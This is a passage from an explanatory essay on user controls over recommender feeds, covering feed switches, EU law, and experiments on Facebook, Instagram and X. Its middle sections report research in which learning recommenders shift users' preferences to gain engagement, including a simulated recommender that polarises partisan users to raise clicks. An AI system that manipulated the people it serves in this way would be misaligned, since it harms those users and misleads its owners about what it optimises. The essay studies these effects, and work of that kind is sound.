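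These findings can be reconciled. The automated accounts pressed the button repeatedly and had only just started watching the topic they were trying to remove. A real viewer might press it twice, after years of watching similar videos. YouTube may also have improved the button between the two studies. Together, the findings suggest that the control can work for someone persistent enough, on one part of the site.

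Liu and colleagues also surveyed 300 American adults who use YouTube, and 44 per cent did not know that the "Not interested" button existed. Of those who knew of it, about 83 per cent said they had used it to remove unwanted recommendations. That is roughly 46 per cent of everyone surveyed, which seems at odds with work cited by Carroll and colleagues that drew on industry experience and found that users rarely use these controls. The real share may be lower than the survey suggests, because people tend to overstate how often they do sensible things.

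Part of the difficulty is that users get little evidence that a control has done anything. In *Rethinking User Empowerment in AI Recommender System*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) showed 19 people a mock-up of a TikTok-like app with features designed to provide that evidence. One set of sliders changed how much the app relied on a person's searches, clicks, friends or stated interests. Existing apps mostly offer what the researchers call blunt on/off switches. A "data diary" recorded how each action, such as skipping a video, had changed later recommendations. The mock-up had no real ranker behind it, so the interviews can't show whether people would keep using these features. But such a diary would let users discover that their override had changed little or nothing, which none of Meta's announcements offers.

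### Limits on time

Some controls are meant to end the session without changing the ranking. In 2023 TikTok gave users under 18 a default limit of 60 minutes a day, after which they had to enter a passcode to continue. The tool reduced teenagers' average use from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107, according to internal TikTok findings quoted in a Kentucky lawsuit. NPR reported the findings in 2024 after officials failed to redact them properly.

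That is a fall of 1.4 per cent, and the average remained far above the limit. The documents also suggest that TikTok judged the tool partly by whether press coverage of it improved public trust, and a project manager wrote that reducing time spent was not the goal. TikTok said the lawsuit used misleading quotations and took old documents out of context. Because teenagers can enter the passcode themselves, the tool is more a reminder than a limit. European regulators have since criticised TikTok's time controls on similar grounds in their case on addictive design.

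Instagram's protections for teenagers also did poorly in an outside test. *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* (2025) was produced by Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineer, with campaign groups and Cybersecurity for Democracy, a research group at New York University and Northeastern University. They examined 47 safety tools and found that 30 had disappeared or did not work as described, 9 worked with limitations, and 8 worked fully. Meta said the report misrepresented its tools and how they work. Several of the organisations involved campaign against Meta, so the individual tests deserve a close look, though whether a tool still exists does not depend on interpretation.

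Many of these 47 tools limit who can contact a teenager, so the totals are weak evidence about control over ranking. They do raise a problem that affects every setting for content, accounts and time on Meta's *User Control* page. The company can announce a setting and later fail to maintain it, and users have no easy way of finding out.

### Turning the ranking off

The chronological feed is the strongest control that most platforms offer, and the largest experiment on it took place during the 2020 US election. Andrew Guess, Neil Malhotra, Jennifer Pan and colleagues worked with Meta to study about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users who had agreed to take part (*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?*, 2023). For three months from late September, Meta gave a randomly chosen group on each platform a newest-first feed and left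 the others with the usual ranking.

People in the chronological groups used the apps less. The participants were heavier users than most, so the researchers compared them with the average American user of each app. On Facebook, those with the ranked feed spent 73 per cent more time than that average and those with the chronological feed spent 37 per cent more, so the chronological group spent about 21 per cent less time than the ranked group (1.37 ÷ 1.73 ≈ 0.79). On Instagram, the two groups were 107 and 84 per cent above average, a difference of about 11 per cent by the same calculation.

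The chronological feed on Facebook also changed what people saw. It showed fewer uncivil posts and more posts from politically moderate friends, but also about 15 per cent more political content and, as mentioned earlier, far more content from untrustworthy sources. The ranker had been pushing some of that material down, so users who turn it off lose whatever protection it gave them.

After three months the researchers found no significant effect on polarisation, political knowledge or the other main attitudes they measured. This is weaker evidence in the algorithm's favour than Meta's supporters have taken it to be. Three months is a short time for political attitudes to change, and everyone else's feed stayed as it was, so participants still talked to friends who were reading ranked posts. An experiment on individuals also cannot detect an effect that works by changing what politicians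 and publishers choose to post. A 2023 experiment on X found that turning the ranked feed on shifted some political opinions, but turning it off did not shift them back.

Facebook's emergency measures around the election also weaken the comparison, most of all for the finding on untrustworthy sources and less for time spent. The null result on attitudes suggests only that a chronological feed did little to change minds compared with a ranked feed that Meta ran unusually cautiously for part of the period.

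In September 2026, Mosseri gave a much larger figure, telling Australian journalists that engagement can fall by as much as 50 per cent on a chronological feed and that satisfaction drops sharply (Constantin, 2026, *Instagram’s head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm*). This doesn't contradict Guess and colleagues, because engagement and time are different measures and Instagram now relies much more on recommendations than it did in 2020. Mosseri's figure is also an upper one, and he was arguing against a law when he gave it.

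Constantin replies that the law's supporters want lower engagement. That doesn't address Mosseri's point about satisfaction, and a fall in satisfaction would be a loss to users. Mosseri's explanation is that a newest-first feed fills up with posts from companies, brands and publishers, who post far more often than friends do. Constantin agrees but blames Instagram, arguing that its ranked feed led professional accounts to post constantly. Neither shows that users have to choose between full ranking and strict time order. A feed limited to friends, or one that showed each account at most twice a day, would keep brand posts from filling the feed without predicting anything about the reader.

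### A legal right to the switch

Article 27 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, requires a platform to explain in plain language the main criteria its recommender uses and any options users have to change them. If there are several options, users must be able to pick one at any time, using an easily accessible control in the part of the app that shows the ranked content.

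Article 38 also requires the largest services, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to offer at least one version of each recommender that does not use profiling. Profiling is automated processing of personal data to predict things such as a person's interests or behaviour. A chronological feed of followed accounts satisfies this requirement, and a list of the most popular posts in a country could too. The law gives users the right to stop a recommender from using profiling, but it doesn't require the unprofiled version to be the default.

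Meta offered feeds without profiling on Facebook and Instagram, but users had to look for them, and the apps went back to the profiled feed when a user moved to another section or reopened the app. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, sued, arguing among other things that voters needed a feed they could control before the national election in October 2025. On 2 October the Amsterdam District Court ruled in the group's favour. It treated the resetting as a dark pattern, a design that steers people away from their own choice. The Digital Services Act prohibits such designs.

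The court ordered Meta to make the option easy to reach for Dutch users and to keep a user's choice in place until she changed it. It set a penalty of €100,000 for each day of delay, up to €5 million. Meta disagreed with the ruling and said it would appeal. The ruling is a limited precedent because it came from an urgent proceeding about one country, but it addressed an easily overlooked weakness, which is that a user's choice may not last. Someone who opens an app ten times a day and has to switch feeds each time must make the same choice 70 times a week. She will sometimes forget, and then she gets the owner's default.

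Australia's "My Feed, My Way" proposal would require platforms to prompt users to turn the ranking off, whereas European users must find the option themselves. Constantin describes it as part of the government's draft Digital Duty of Care bill, on which Australia was still consulting on 10 September 2026. The duty was therefore only a proposal when Mosseri criticised it, and its final wording could still change how often the prompt appears and what it must include.

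### Why the default matters so much

A default is the setting that applies unless the user changes it. Some people keep it because they like it, while others don't know they have a choice, or mean to look into it and never do. The opt-out rate doesn't distinguish between these groups, so a low rate is poor evidence that users are content.

Good figures on how many people switch off a feed's ranking are scarce. Meta launched the new Facebook tools without saying how many people use the similar ones on Instagram. The closest figures are for Instagram's parental supervision. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that fewer than 10 per cent of teenagers on Instagram had it turned on by the end of 2022, and that only a single-digit percentage of the parents involved had then changed any settings. Supervision takes two people to set up, so these figures probably understate how many adults would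 use a simple switch.

The effect of a control on a platform as a whole depends on both the share of people who use it and how much it changes for each of them:

total change = share who switch × average change for those who switch

Suppose that switching to a chronological feed halves a person's engagement, as in Mosseri's upper figure. If 4 per cent of users find and use the setting, total engagement falls by 2 per cent. If a prompt persuades 40 per cent to switch, it falls by 20 per cent. The 4 and 40 per cent figures are invented, but they illustrate why a company might tolerate a powerful switch in a menu and strongly oppose a much milder-looking rule that requires it to ask people whether they want to use the switch.

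A platform that stands to lose a fifth of its engagement also has a reason to word the prompt carefully. "Turn off personalisation and miss posts you love?" and "See posts from people you follow, newest first?" describe the same switch. The platform will test which wording gets fewer people to press yes, unless the law fixes the text or lets somebody else write it.

Making the chronological feed the default would have the largest effect, but it would make the feed slightly worse for the many people who are happy with the ranking, and they would then have to find the setting that restores it. The Twitter study described earlier found that users slightly preferred the ranked feed overall, though not its political tweets. A prompt lets each user choose, as long as the app remembers the answer.

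## User override when the recommender has shaped the user's preferences

Preference shaping is a change in what a user wants caused by the system's choices. Users have a real choice when an app prompts them to pick a feed and saves their answer, but what they want may depend partly on what the feed has already shown them. If months of ranking have changed what a user asks for, the platform could do exactly as she asks and still get the answer that suits it.

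### A switch that works and changes nothing

In the earlier three-policy example, a user rated the maximum-engagement feed (A) at −1 and the feed that gave her what she asked for (C) at 3, with a chronological feed at 0. Suppose now that her rating of A can change. Each month she spends on A closes a fifth of the gap between her present rating and a ceiling of 5:

next rating = present rating + 0.2 × (5 − present rating)

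Her rating of A rises from −1 to 0.2 after one month, 3.03 after five and about 4 after eight. Her ratings of the other feeds do not change.

She picks C if the platform asks her in the first week, but A if it asks after eight months. Nobody pressures her either time, and the app complies at once. A law that required the platform to ask, but let it decide when, would therefore let the owner choose her answer. The harm A does to other people is also still 3, however much she has come to like it.

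The growth rate in this example is invented, and exposure can also weaken a preference, since people get tired of things. How far the example applies to real feeds depends on whether a ranker's objective rewards causing such shifts and whether real users' preferences change this much.

### Why a learning system may change its users

A ranker that optimises only for the next click can shift people's tastes by accident. When a ranker learns from results over a longer period, shifting those tastes can improve its results. Russell warns, for example, of feeds that make their users more predictable.

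*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies a recommender scored on how accurately it predicts clicks. It can raise its score by predicting better or by making its audience more predictable. The second method is a case of auto-induced distributional shift, in which an algorithm changes the distribution of its own inputs. The recommender might change readers' interests or drive away readers who are hard to predict.

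Engineers can hide this incentive by training the system only on immediate results, so that it isn't rewarded for the later benefit. Krueger and colleagues tested this protection. In one test, a learner could take an action that lowered its reward by 0.5 now and raised it by 1 at the next step. The learner was supposed to count only the present step and so refuse, and the basic learners almost always did. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners at once and regularly replaces the worst 20 per cent with copies of the best. Large populations trained this way often took the action, probably in part because the selection step rewarded learners for results over a longer period than any of them was meant to consider.

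The same thing happened in a small simulated news service, where reading an article made people more interested in its topic. Population-based training made the predictions accurate sooner but also changed readers' interests faster and further. Krueger and colleagues tried moving learners between copies of the simulation so that none could benefit from changes it had caused. This worked in the simple tests but failed in the news service.

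Companies do something a little like population-based training when they run several versions of a ranker for three months and keep the one with the most engagement. Their engineers could truthfully say that the ranker optimises only for the next click, even though the company selected it for engagement over three months.

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) simulated a feed to show what a longer-sighted learner might do. The recommender used Q-learning, the same trial-and-error method as the simulated trading programs described earlier, and made 30 recommendations to each user from a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. Based on research on real social media users, they assumed that seeing posts from the other side makes partisans keener on posts from their own side.

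The recommender used roughly the first quarter of the session to learn what left-wing users liked. It then showed them mostly right-wing posts, which they rarely clicked, before switching to left-wing posts for the second half. This sequence could increase total clicks if the right-wing posts made users more likely to click left-wing ones later. A strongly left-wing user started with a 0.4 chance of clicking a left-wing post and a 0.1 chance of clicking a right-wing one, so 30 left-wing posts would get 12 clicks on average. Suppose that seeing eight right-wing posts first raised the 0.4 to 0.6 (the 0.6 is invented). Those eight would get only 0.8 clicks on average, but the other 22 posts, all left-wing, would get 13.2, for a total of 14.

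The recommender used the mirror image of this strategy on right-wing users but did not use it on centrists, because nothing it showed them changed their tastes. Most worryingly, a simple rule without the polarising phase earned about as many clicks, yet training kept producing the version that polarised users. An owner who compared the two on engagement alone would have little reason to notice the difference. But Kasirzadeh and Evans built the polarising effect into their simulated users, so the result is evidence that a learner will exploit such an effect, not that real users have it.

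### Shorter horizons and penalties

Making the system plan fewer steps ahead could remove its incentive to change the user's preferences. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) describe Bob, who does not want to see conspiracy theories but would love them if he became a believer. Showing them to him scores −100 the first time and 100 each time after that. A system that plans two steps ahead gains nothing overall by showing them, but one that plans three steps ahead gains 100, so it converts him.

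A short horizon would protect Bob, but it also encourages clickbait, as YouTube's old click rule did. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no choice of horizon removes every incentive to influence users.

Another approach keeps the long horizon but penalises the system for changing users' preferences. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues trained a model on records of what simulated users had seen and chosen. They used it to infer the users' preferences and predict, before deployment, how a new recommender would change them. The researchers then scored each recommender's choices against three sets of preferences: those the users had at the time, which measures ordinary engagement; those they had started with; and those they would have developed on a random feed, a rough stand-in for having no recommender. They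 trained the penalised system to do well on all three.

| Recommender | Engagement | By original preferences | By random-feed preferences |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Short horizon, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, the long-horizon system earned the most engagement by shifting users' preferences so far that their original selves would have got nothing from its recommendations. The penalty fixed most of this, but the penalised system earned 30 per cent less engagement than the unpenalised one. Carroll and colleagues describe this loss as slight, though an owner who profits from engagement would not. These figures come from simulated users whom the researchers deliberately made easy to manipulate.

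Mariano and Frasca (2026), in *Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*, worked out mathematically how large such penalties need to be when users also influence each other. In the simplest case, with a single weight for each goal, opinions are sure to settle down if

drift penalty + polarisation penalty > (engagement weight)² ÷ (4 × exposure penalty)

The exposure penalty limits how hard the system pushes. Because the engagement weight is squared, an owner who doubles it needs four times the drift and polarisation penalties to keep the same guarantee. If the engagement weight is too high, opinions in the model can grow without limit. These results are theoretical and not based on user data, but they suggest that a small fixed penalty might not be enough if an owner keeps raising the engagement weight.

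### The experiment on X

The best field evidence on shaping comes from X, where users in 2023 could choose between a ranked and a chronological feed. In *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov and paid them to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks that summer. X had no part in the study. Of the 4,965 people who finished, 1,206 had been using the chronological feed and 3,759 the ranked one, so the researchers could measure the effect of turning the ranking on for the first group and off for the second.

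The table gives the effects in standard deviations, with 95 per cent confidence intervals where the paper's text includes them. On the political measures, positive numbers mean more conservative or more pro-Kremlin answers.

| Measure | Turning the ranking on | Turning it off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | 0.14 (0.03 to 0.25) | −0.06 (−0.12 to 0.01) |
| Conservative policy priorities | 0.11 (0.02 to 0.20) | 0.04, not significant |
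| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | 0.08 (0.01 to 0.16) | 0.00, not significant |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | 0.12 (0.03 to 0.21) | 0.01, not significant |
| All policy and news questions combined | 0.12 (0.04 to 0.21) | 0.02, not significant |
| Partisanship and hostility between parties | 0.00, not significant | 0.00, not significant |

An effect of 0.12 would move someone from the 50th percentile of opinion to about the 55th. That is modest for one person but fairly large for seven weeks of using a setting that three-quarters of the participants already used. The largest difference on a single question was in views of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. People who switched to the ranked feed were 7.4 percentage points less likely to view him positively (1.8 to 13.0).

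Newly followed accounts probably explain part of the asymmetry. The ranked feed showed more posts from political activists and 58 per cent fewer from news organisations than the chronological feed. Among people who had the ranking turned on, 11.7 per cent followed conservative accounts by the end, compared with 8.0 per cent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The researchers also found that, after seven weeks on the ranked feed, people's chronological feeds would have contained a larger share of posts from conservative accounts than the other group's, by 9 percentage points (2.6 to 15.5), or 60 per cent.

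The recommender's influence on users' preferences weakens the strongest control that most platforms offer, the chronological feed. That feed removes the ranker but keeps the list of followed accounts, which the ranker may have helped the user build. This lasting influence is also one possible explanation for the null result in Guess and colleagues' experiment on Facebook and Instagram, which only turned the ranking off.

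Gauthier and colleagues compared users who had actively chosen the chronological feed with users who mostly had the default, rather than turning the ranking on and later off for the same people. They adjusted for differences in age and education, but the two groups may also have differed in how much they like to control what they see. The lasting effect is therefore a plausible reading of the data, but the experiment did not observe it directly.

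The political results seem to come mainly from Republicans and independents, though the sample was too small to test this reliably. They also cover only one platform in one summer, under an owner with his own preferences. Changing a user's view of Zelensky is different from changing her view of the feed, and the three-policy example depends on users coming to *like* A. The closest evidence here is that people who had the ranking turned on were 5.2 percentage points less likely to cut back on X (0.7 to 9.7), but nobody asked them whether they would choose the ranked feed again.

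Research on YouTube, however, suggests that people who watch a lot of partisan videos are mostly looking for them. Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2024) compared automated accounts that copied real people's viewing with accounts that followed YouTube's recommendations. The accounts that followed the recommendations saw less partisan material on average, and the difference was largest when they started from a heavily partisan history.

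That is good evidence that YouTube did not pull typical viewers towards extremes in that period, but weaker evidence about preference shaping, because an automated account has no opinions to change. Studies in which people stopped using a platform are more informative. According to Gauthier and colleagues, giving up Facebook in 2018 reduced political polarisation, while a similar study in 2020 found fewer self-reported votes for Trump, though the result did not meet the study's own threshold for significance.

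Together, these studies make it likely that recommenders shape users' preferences somewhat, especially through the accounts people follow. They fall far short of showing that a typical user's rating of a feed rises from −1 to 4.

### Weak self-control is a different problem

Someone may keep using a feed she dislikes because she finds it hard to stop, even if the feed hasn't changed what she wants. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* models such a person as having two systems, an impulsive one that enjoys the next post and a reflective one that cares about how she spends her evening.

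A simplified version of the model with invented numbers shows how engagement can mislead a platform. Seeing what her friends have posted is worth 3 to a user, and she loses 0.25 in time on each post she scrolls through. After each post, an impulse keeps her scrolling with probability p, so her average session is 1/(1 − p) posts long. When p is 0.8, she sees 5 posts and has a net gain of 1.75. A more tempting feed raises p to 0.9, which doubles her session to 10 posts and cuts her gain to 0.5. At 0.95, she sees 20 posts and has a net loss of 2, so on reflection she deletes the app. Engagement rises with each increase in p, then drops to zero when she leaves. In the same model, though, a session that grows because the posts have become more worthwhile can leave her better off.

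Some users want less of their feed, and the recommender has never changed that opinion. They would say so if asked in a calm moment, and a time limit that they couldn't easily cancel would help them. A user whose preferences the recommender has shaped would say, even in a calm moment, that she was happy with her feed, so she wouldn't set a limit.

In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song used a randomised experiment to test for self-control problems. Participants who were allowed to limit their own future screen time used the limits and spent substantially less time on social media. Someone with perfect self-control would have no use for such limits. The economists estimated from their model that self-control problems cause 31 per cent of social media use.

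They also paid some participants to use social media less for a while, and these people continued to use it less after the payments stopped. This suggests that using social media today increases the desire to use it tomorrow. Such a habit is a mild form of preference shaping, so the two problems overlap in practice. The 31 per cent is an estimate of how much use people would avoid with better self-control. It leaves out any use they have come to approve of because of the feed.

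### Whose verdict should count

Once preferences change, somebody has to decide which version of the user gets the final say. Carroll and colleagues, in their 2024 paper, set this out with a formula that adds up how good each step is according to one state of mind, θ:

value = Σ R_θ(situation, action, next situation)

R_θ is the rating that a person in state of mind θ gives to a step. People in different states of mind rate the same step differently, and the mathematics does not determine which θ to use.

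The choice matters a great deal in the three-policy example. The table compares two years on A with two years on C, using the growth rate given earlier.

| Who judges | Two years of A | Two years of C | Preferred feed |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| The user before she tried A | −24 | 72 | C |
| The user in each month, judging that month | 90 | 72 | A |
| The user after two years on A | 119 | 72 | A |

Trusting the user's original preferences prevents the platform from manufacturing her consent, but it also leaves her no way to change her mind. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a therapy chatbot trained on what a patient wanted at the start. If he arrived attached to unhealthy ways of thinking, the chatbot would keep encouraging them. They also borrow the philosopher Derek Parfit's case of a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet. An assistant optimising for that ambition would push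 him into poetry and keep him there, even though he would come to hate it.

**The present self.** Most laws and app settings let the person using the app now decide, since she has to live with the feed. But a system that scores each moment by the user's feelings at that moment can raise its score by changing those feelings, as it did with Bob. The result can also depend on the period counted. Over one year, the monthly ratings add up to 32 for A and 36 for C, so C wins, but over two years A wins.

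Relying on a user's later judgement is appealing because people often understand an experience better once it is over. But that judgement is also the easiest for a recommender to manufacture. If only the user's final opinion counts, the system can ignore every earlier complaint as long as it eventually wins the user over.

**Preferences without the recommender.** One way to try to isolate the recommender's influence is to ask what the user would have wanted if she had never used it, but nobody can observe that. The random feed in the 2022 simulation is a crude substitute, since nobody has ever lived with one. A platform could do better by keeping a small random group of new users off the ranked feed for a year and comparing their wants with everyone else's, but this would give only an average, not an answer for any particular user. The standard also treats changes that might be good for the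 user as suspect, such as the new interests a pupil gains from a language tutor.

Carroll and colleagues also consider requiring unanimity, so that a system could influence someone only if every version of her it might produce would prefer the result to having no system. In the three-policy example, with the chronological feed standing in for no system, this rule sensibly excludes A, which the original user rates at −1, and permits B and C. In Bob's case, however, it forbids the system from doing anything, as it would whenever even one possible self objected. They compared eight such standards in total and found that each either permits unwanted influence or forbids too much.

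In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster discussed a similar problem, in which people stop wanting what they cannot have, like the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. He argued that satisfying such preferences is poor evidence that people are well off. One way he distinguished them from preferences learned through experience was to ask whether they reverse when the options change.

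Elster's account only partly fits a feed. The user can reach the alternative by changing one setting, but she may never see the posts that might have interested her in something else. His test could also give the wrong answer on X. Opinions there did not move back when the ranking was turned off, probably because people still followed the same accounts, but this could be mistaken for real learning.

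Richard Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) proposes giving weight to past, present and future selves instead of choosing one of them. Suppose the user's self before A gets a weight of w and their self after two years on A gets 1 − w. Then A is worth −24w + 119(1 − w), which is more than C's 72 only if the earlier self gets less than about a third of the weight.

This approach handles ordinary change well, such as deciding whether to have children when parenthood will change what you value. It is less convincing when a company produces one of the selves for profit. The more contented the platform makes the user's later self, the more that self counts in the decision. One could give less weight to selves that came about through manipulation, but that requires knowing which ones they are, and the feed may also have shaped the person choosing the weights.

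No single version of a user's preferences is safe to rely on in every case, so it helps to compare them. If her earlier opinion, her present one and the opinions of similar people who never used the ranked feed all agree, there is little reason to doubt her choice. If they conflict, her choice is weaker evidence that the feed is good for her. In either case, her choice is no evidence of how the feed affects anyone else.

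### If every preference has a cause

Someone could fairly reply that feeds are not special, because parents, teachers, friends and advertisers also shape what people want. If that influence were enough to discount a preference, no one's preferences would count, and whoever did the discounting could dismiss any choice they disliked. A woman who says she likes her feed has good reason to resent an expert who tells her that she doesn't really like it.

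The first half of this reply is correct. Carroll and colleagues point out that the mathematics of Bob's case would be the same if the story replaced conspiracy theories with something he would be glad to have discovered. So the fact that an influence changed him can't by itself determine whether it is welcome.

The answer may depend on how the user's preferences changed. A good teacher changes what her pupils want, but she generally does it by giving them reasons, and she would stop if she thought the result was bad for them. The simulated recommender polarised its users only because that brought more clicks, and it would have pushed them just as hard in any other direction that brought as many. Krueger and colleagues distinguish removing a system's incentive to change people from giving it an incentive to keep them the same. They think the first is often better, because people should remain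 free to change their minds when they meet a good argument.

That distinction removes much of the worry about paternalism. A rule against training a ranker to score higher by changing users' preferences restricts the company and still lets users choose their own feeds. Overruling a user's choice because the recommender influenced it is much harder to justify, especially when the choice mainly affects her.

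The distinction doesn't help people whose preferences a feed has already shaped. It is also hard to enforce, because a system can acquire the incentive without anyone intending it to, as the population-based training tests showed.

### Resets, advance rules, delays and time away

Users can also try to protect themselves with remedies that address different parts of the problem, but the most familiar remedy addresses the wrong part.

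A reset clears what the system has recorded about the user but doesn't change her preferences. In the three-policy example, she still rates A at 4 after the reset, so she keeps choosing it and her clicks soon rebuild her old profile. Instagram's recommendations similarly start to personalise again from users' behaviour after a reset, and reviewing the accounts they follow is optional. The X results suggest that this review could matter more than the reset.

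Resets work better when the system has inferred a user's preferences incorrectly. Trattner (2026), in *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?*, imagines reading about a serious illness for two weeks while a friend waits for test results. The results are reassuring, but the feed continues to show articles about the disease, which the user clearly no longer wants. Trattner, who researches news recommenders, argues that if a user pauses a topic for a month, the pause should last the month even if she reads one related article. This standard is useful because her clicks will gradually outweigh her request if the system treats it as just one more signal. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on protecting minors also recommend permanent resets and lasting effects from user feedback, but they are voluntary.

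Rules set in advance give the earlier self some power over the later one. A new user could instruct the app to return her to C every three months unless she objects, or to cap her time at an hour. This is a good remedy for weak self-control, provided that the limit is harder to bypass than TikTok's passcode screen. It is riskier when preferences change. Carroll and colleagues describe a woman called Alice, who tells her assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food and later asks it for a burger. The request alone doesn't show whether she is giving in to temptation or has changed her mind about how she wants to live. A rule that she can cancel with a week's notice is a reasonable compromise, because a craving, unlike a change of mind, will usually pass within a week.

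If a platform makes a user wait a week before a new setting takes effect, the delay filters out impulses but doesn't change preferences the recommender has shaped. A user who rates A at 4 today will still rate it at about 4 next week.

Of these remedies, only time on another feed might change the preference itself. Suppose the user's rating of A falls back towards −1 while she is away, closing a fifth of the gap each month. It drops from 4 to 3 after one month and to 2.2 after two, at which point she would choose C. If it closes only a twentieth of the gap each month, she needs five months away before she would choose C.

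The evidence on breaks is mixed. Seven weeks on X's chronological feed did not measurably change people's political opinions, which suggests that reordering posts is not enough if the sources stay the same. The participants in *Digital Addiction*, who were paid to use social media less, continued to do so afterwards. A break that also involves removing followed accounts, or leaving the platform for a while, would probably work better than a change of setting.

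People who are happy with their feeds have little reason to take such a break, so a platform could start every new user with two weeks on each feed and then ask which one she prefers. In the three-policy example, even a full month on A raises her rating only to 0.2, so she would still choose C, but she would know both feeds. The platform could repeat the trial once a year and show her what she answered last time. She might find that her taste has changed and be glad. But the platform would have to build the trial and choose which feeds to include.

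## Tools that let users override a feed without the platform's help

Users can try to take control of their feeds without the owner's permission. A user can install software that reorders her feed after it leaves the platform's servers, or hand the ranking to another company or an AI agent. She can also join other users in clicking on things they would normally ignore, to change what the platform's ranker learns.

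### Reordering the feed in the browser

A browser extension is a small program that can read and change the pages a person visits, as ad blockers do. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) explains how an extension can reorder a feed. When a user opens X, her browser requests posts from X's server and receives about 35 at a time. The extension intercepts the posts before the page displays them. It scores them, either on her computer or on another server, and reorders them before letting the page load.

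The extension can easily move a post down, because it already has the post and can show it later. Moving a post up is harder, because X picked these 35 posts from a much larger pool that the extension can't see. The extension can scroll ahead in the background to collect more posts, or insert posts from elsewhere, but it can't search the whole pool.

The same team used this method to test whether hostile political posts make people dislike the other party. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 1,256 users of X during the 2024 US presidential campaign. A language model checked each political post for eight features, such as hostility towards the other party or support for undemocratic practices, and a post with at least four counted as hostile. The team's preprint, *Social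 Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), describes the design in detail.

The experiment lasted ten days, and the extension changed nothing for the first three. It then moved hostile posts down in one group's feeds and added hostile posts from other participants' feeds to a second group's. Each group had its own control group with unchanged feeds. The day after the experiment ended, participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm).

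| Change to the feed | People, including controls | Effect on warmth towards the other party | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hostile posts moved down | 727 | +2.11 | 0.15 to 4.06 |
| Hostile posts added | 529 | −2.48 | −4.79 to −0.17 |

Piccardi and colleagues compare each effect to about three years of change in how Americans feel about the other party. Both intervals come close to zero, so the true effects could be much smaller. People who saw fewer hostile posts also reported less anger and sadness while scrolling, but not in the survey afterwards. The study did not test whether the change in warmth lasted.

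The effect on engagement is unclear, although it is usually summarised as zero. With hostile posts moved down, participants' like rate was 4.15 per cent, against 4.96 per cent in the control group, and their repost rate was 0.46 per cent, against 0.74 per cent. Neither difference was statistically significant, but a fall of more than a third in reposts would matter to a platform's owner if it were real. The researchers accept that a larger study might find some effect, though they expect it to be small.

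As a test of user control, the experiment mainly shows that someone other than the owner can change a feed, because the researchers chose the rule. Seventy-four per cent of participants said they had noticed no effect on their experience, so whoever runs such an extension gains some of the platform's power to steer people unnoticed. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University's news site that concerns about censorship led the team not to remove any posts.

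### A library of values

Kolluri, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Alexandria*, built an extension for X that lets the user choose the rule. They collected 145 values from six academic lists, dropped those that could not be judged from a single post, and merged those that overlapped. The 78 that remained include "Wisdom", "Adding humor" and "Offensive Content or Behavior". The user gives each value she cares about a weight between −1 and 1. The extension gathers about 70 posts, and a language model rates how strongly each one expresses each chosen value, from 0 to 2. The score is then

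score = (rating₁ × weight₁) + (rating₂ × weight₂) + … and so on for every chosen value

Suppose a user gives humour a weight of 0.5 and offensive content a weight of −1. A harmless joke that rates 2 for humour scores 1. An equally funny but mildly insulting joke, which rates 1 for offensive content, scores 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 1 = 0, the same as a news report that is neither funny nor offensive.

Unlike the platform controls described earlier, this formula has no term for predicted engagement, so a post doesn't score higher just because users are likely to engage with it. Engagement still influences the result because X's ranker chose the 70 posts.

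In a trial, 257 people re-ranked their feeds an average of 6.8 times in about ten minutes. In separate interviews, 10 of 12 people preferred the full library to a single list of values. These are the first impressions of paid volunteers, and Kolluri and colleagues say that people might go back to engagement ranking over time. In 81 per cent of cases, the language model agreed with human raters about whether a value was present.

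### How an owner can shut these tools out

The simplest barrier is that the big platforms' mobile apps generally don't allow outside software to modify them. When Piccardi and colleagues recruited through one survey company, 4,293 people started the screening task but only 1,753 installed the extension and opened X with it. The rest dropped out mostly because they were using a phone or an unsupported browser. Participants were being paid, so ordinary users would probably be even less likely to install the extension.

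A browser's maker can also limit what extensions do. Chrome used to let an extension inspect and cancel a page's network requests as they happened. In 2019 Google announced a new system, Manifest V3, which limits the number of blocking rules an extension can have and requires it to submit them in advance. Gamba and colleagues describe this as a political choice in technical form, made by a company that sells advertising and so has an interest in what extensions can block. Google said that the new system was faster and that the old one gave malicious extensions too much power. Both points have some merit, the second because an extension that can rearrange a feed can also spy on it.

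Firefox kept the old system, so people who want the strongest ad blockers can switch browsers. Manifest V3 doesn't rule out the re-ranking method described above, which changes how the page handles responses from X's servers. But X could change the format of those responses at any time, and the developers would then have to repair the extension.

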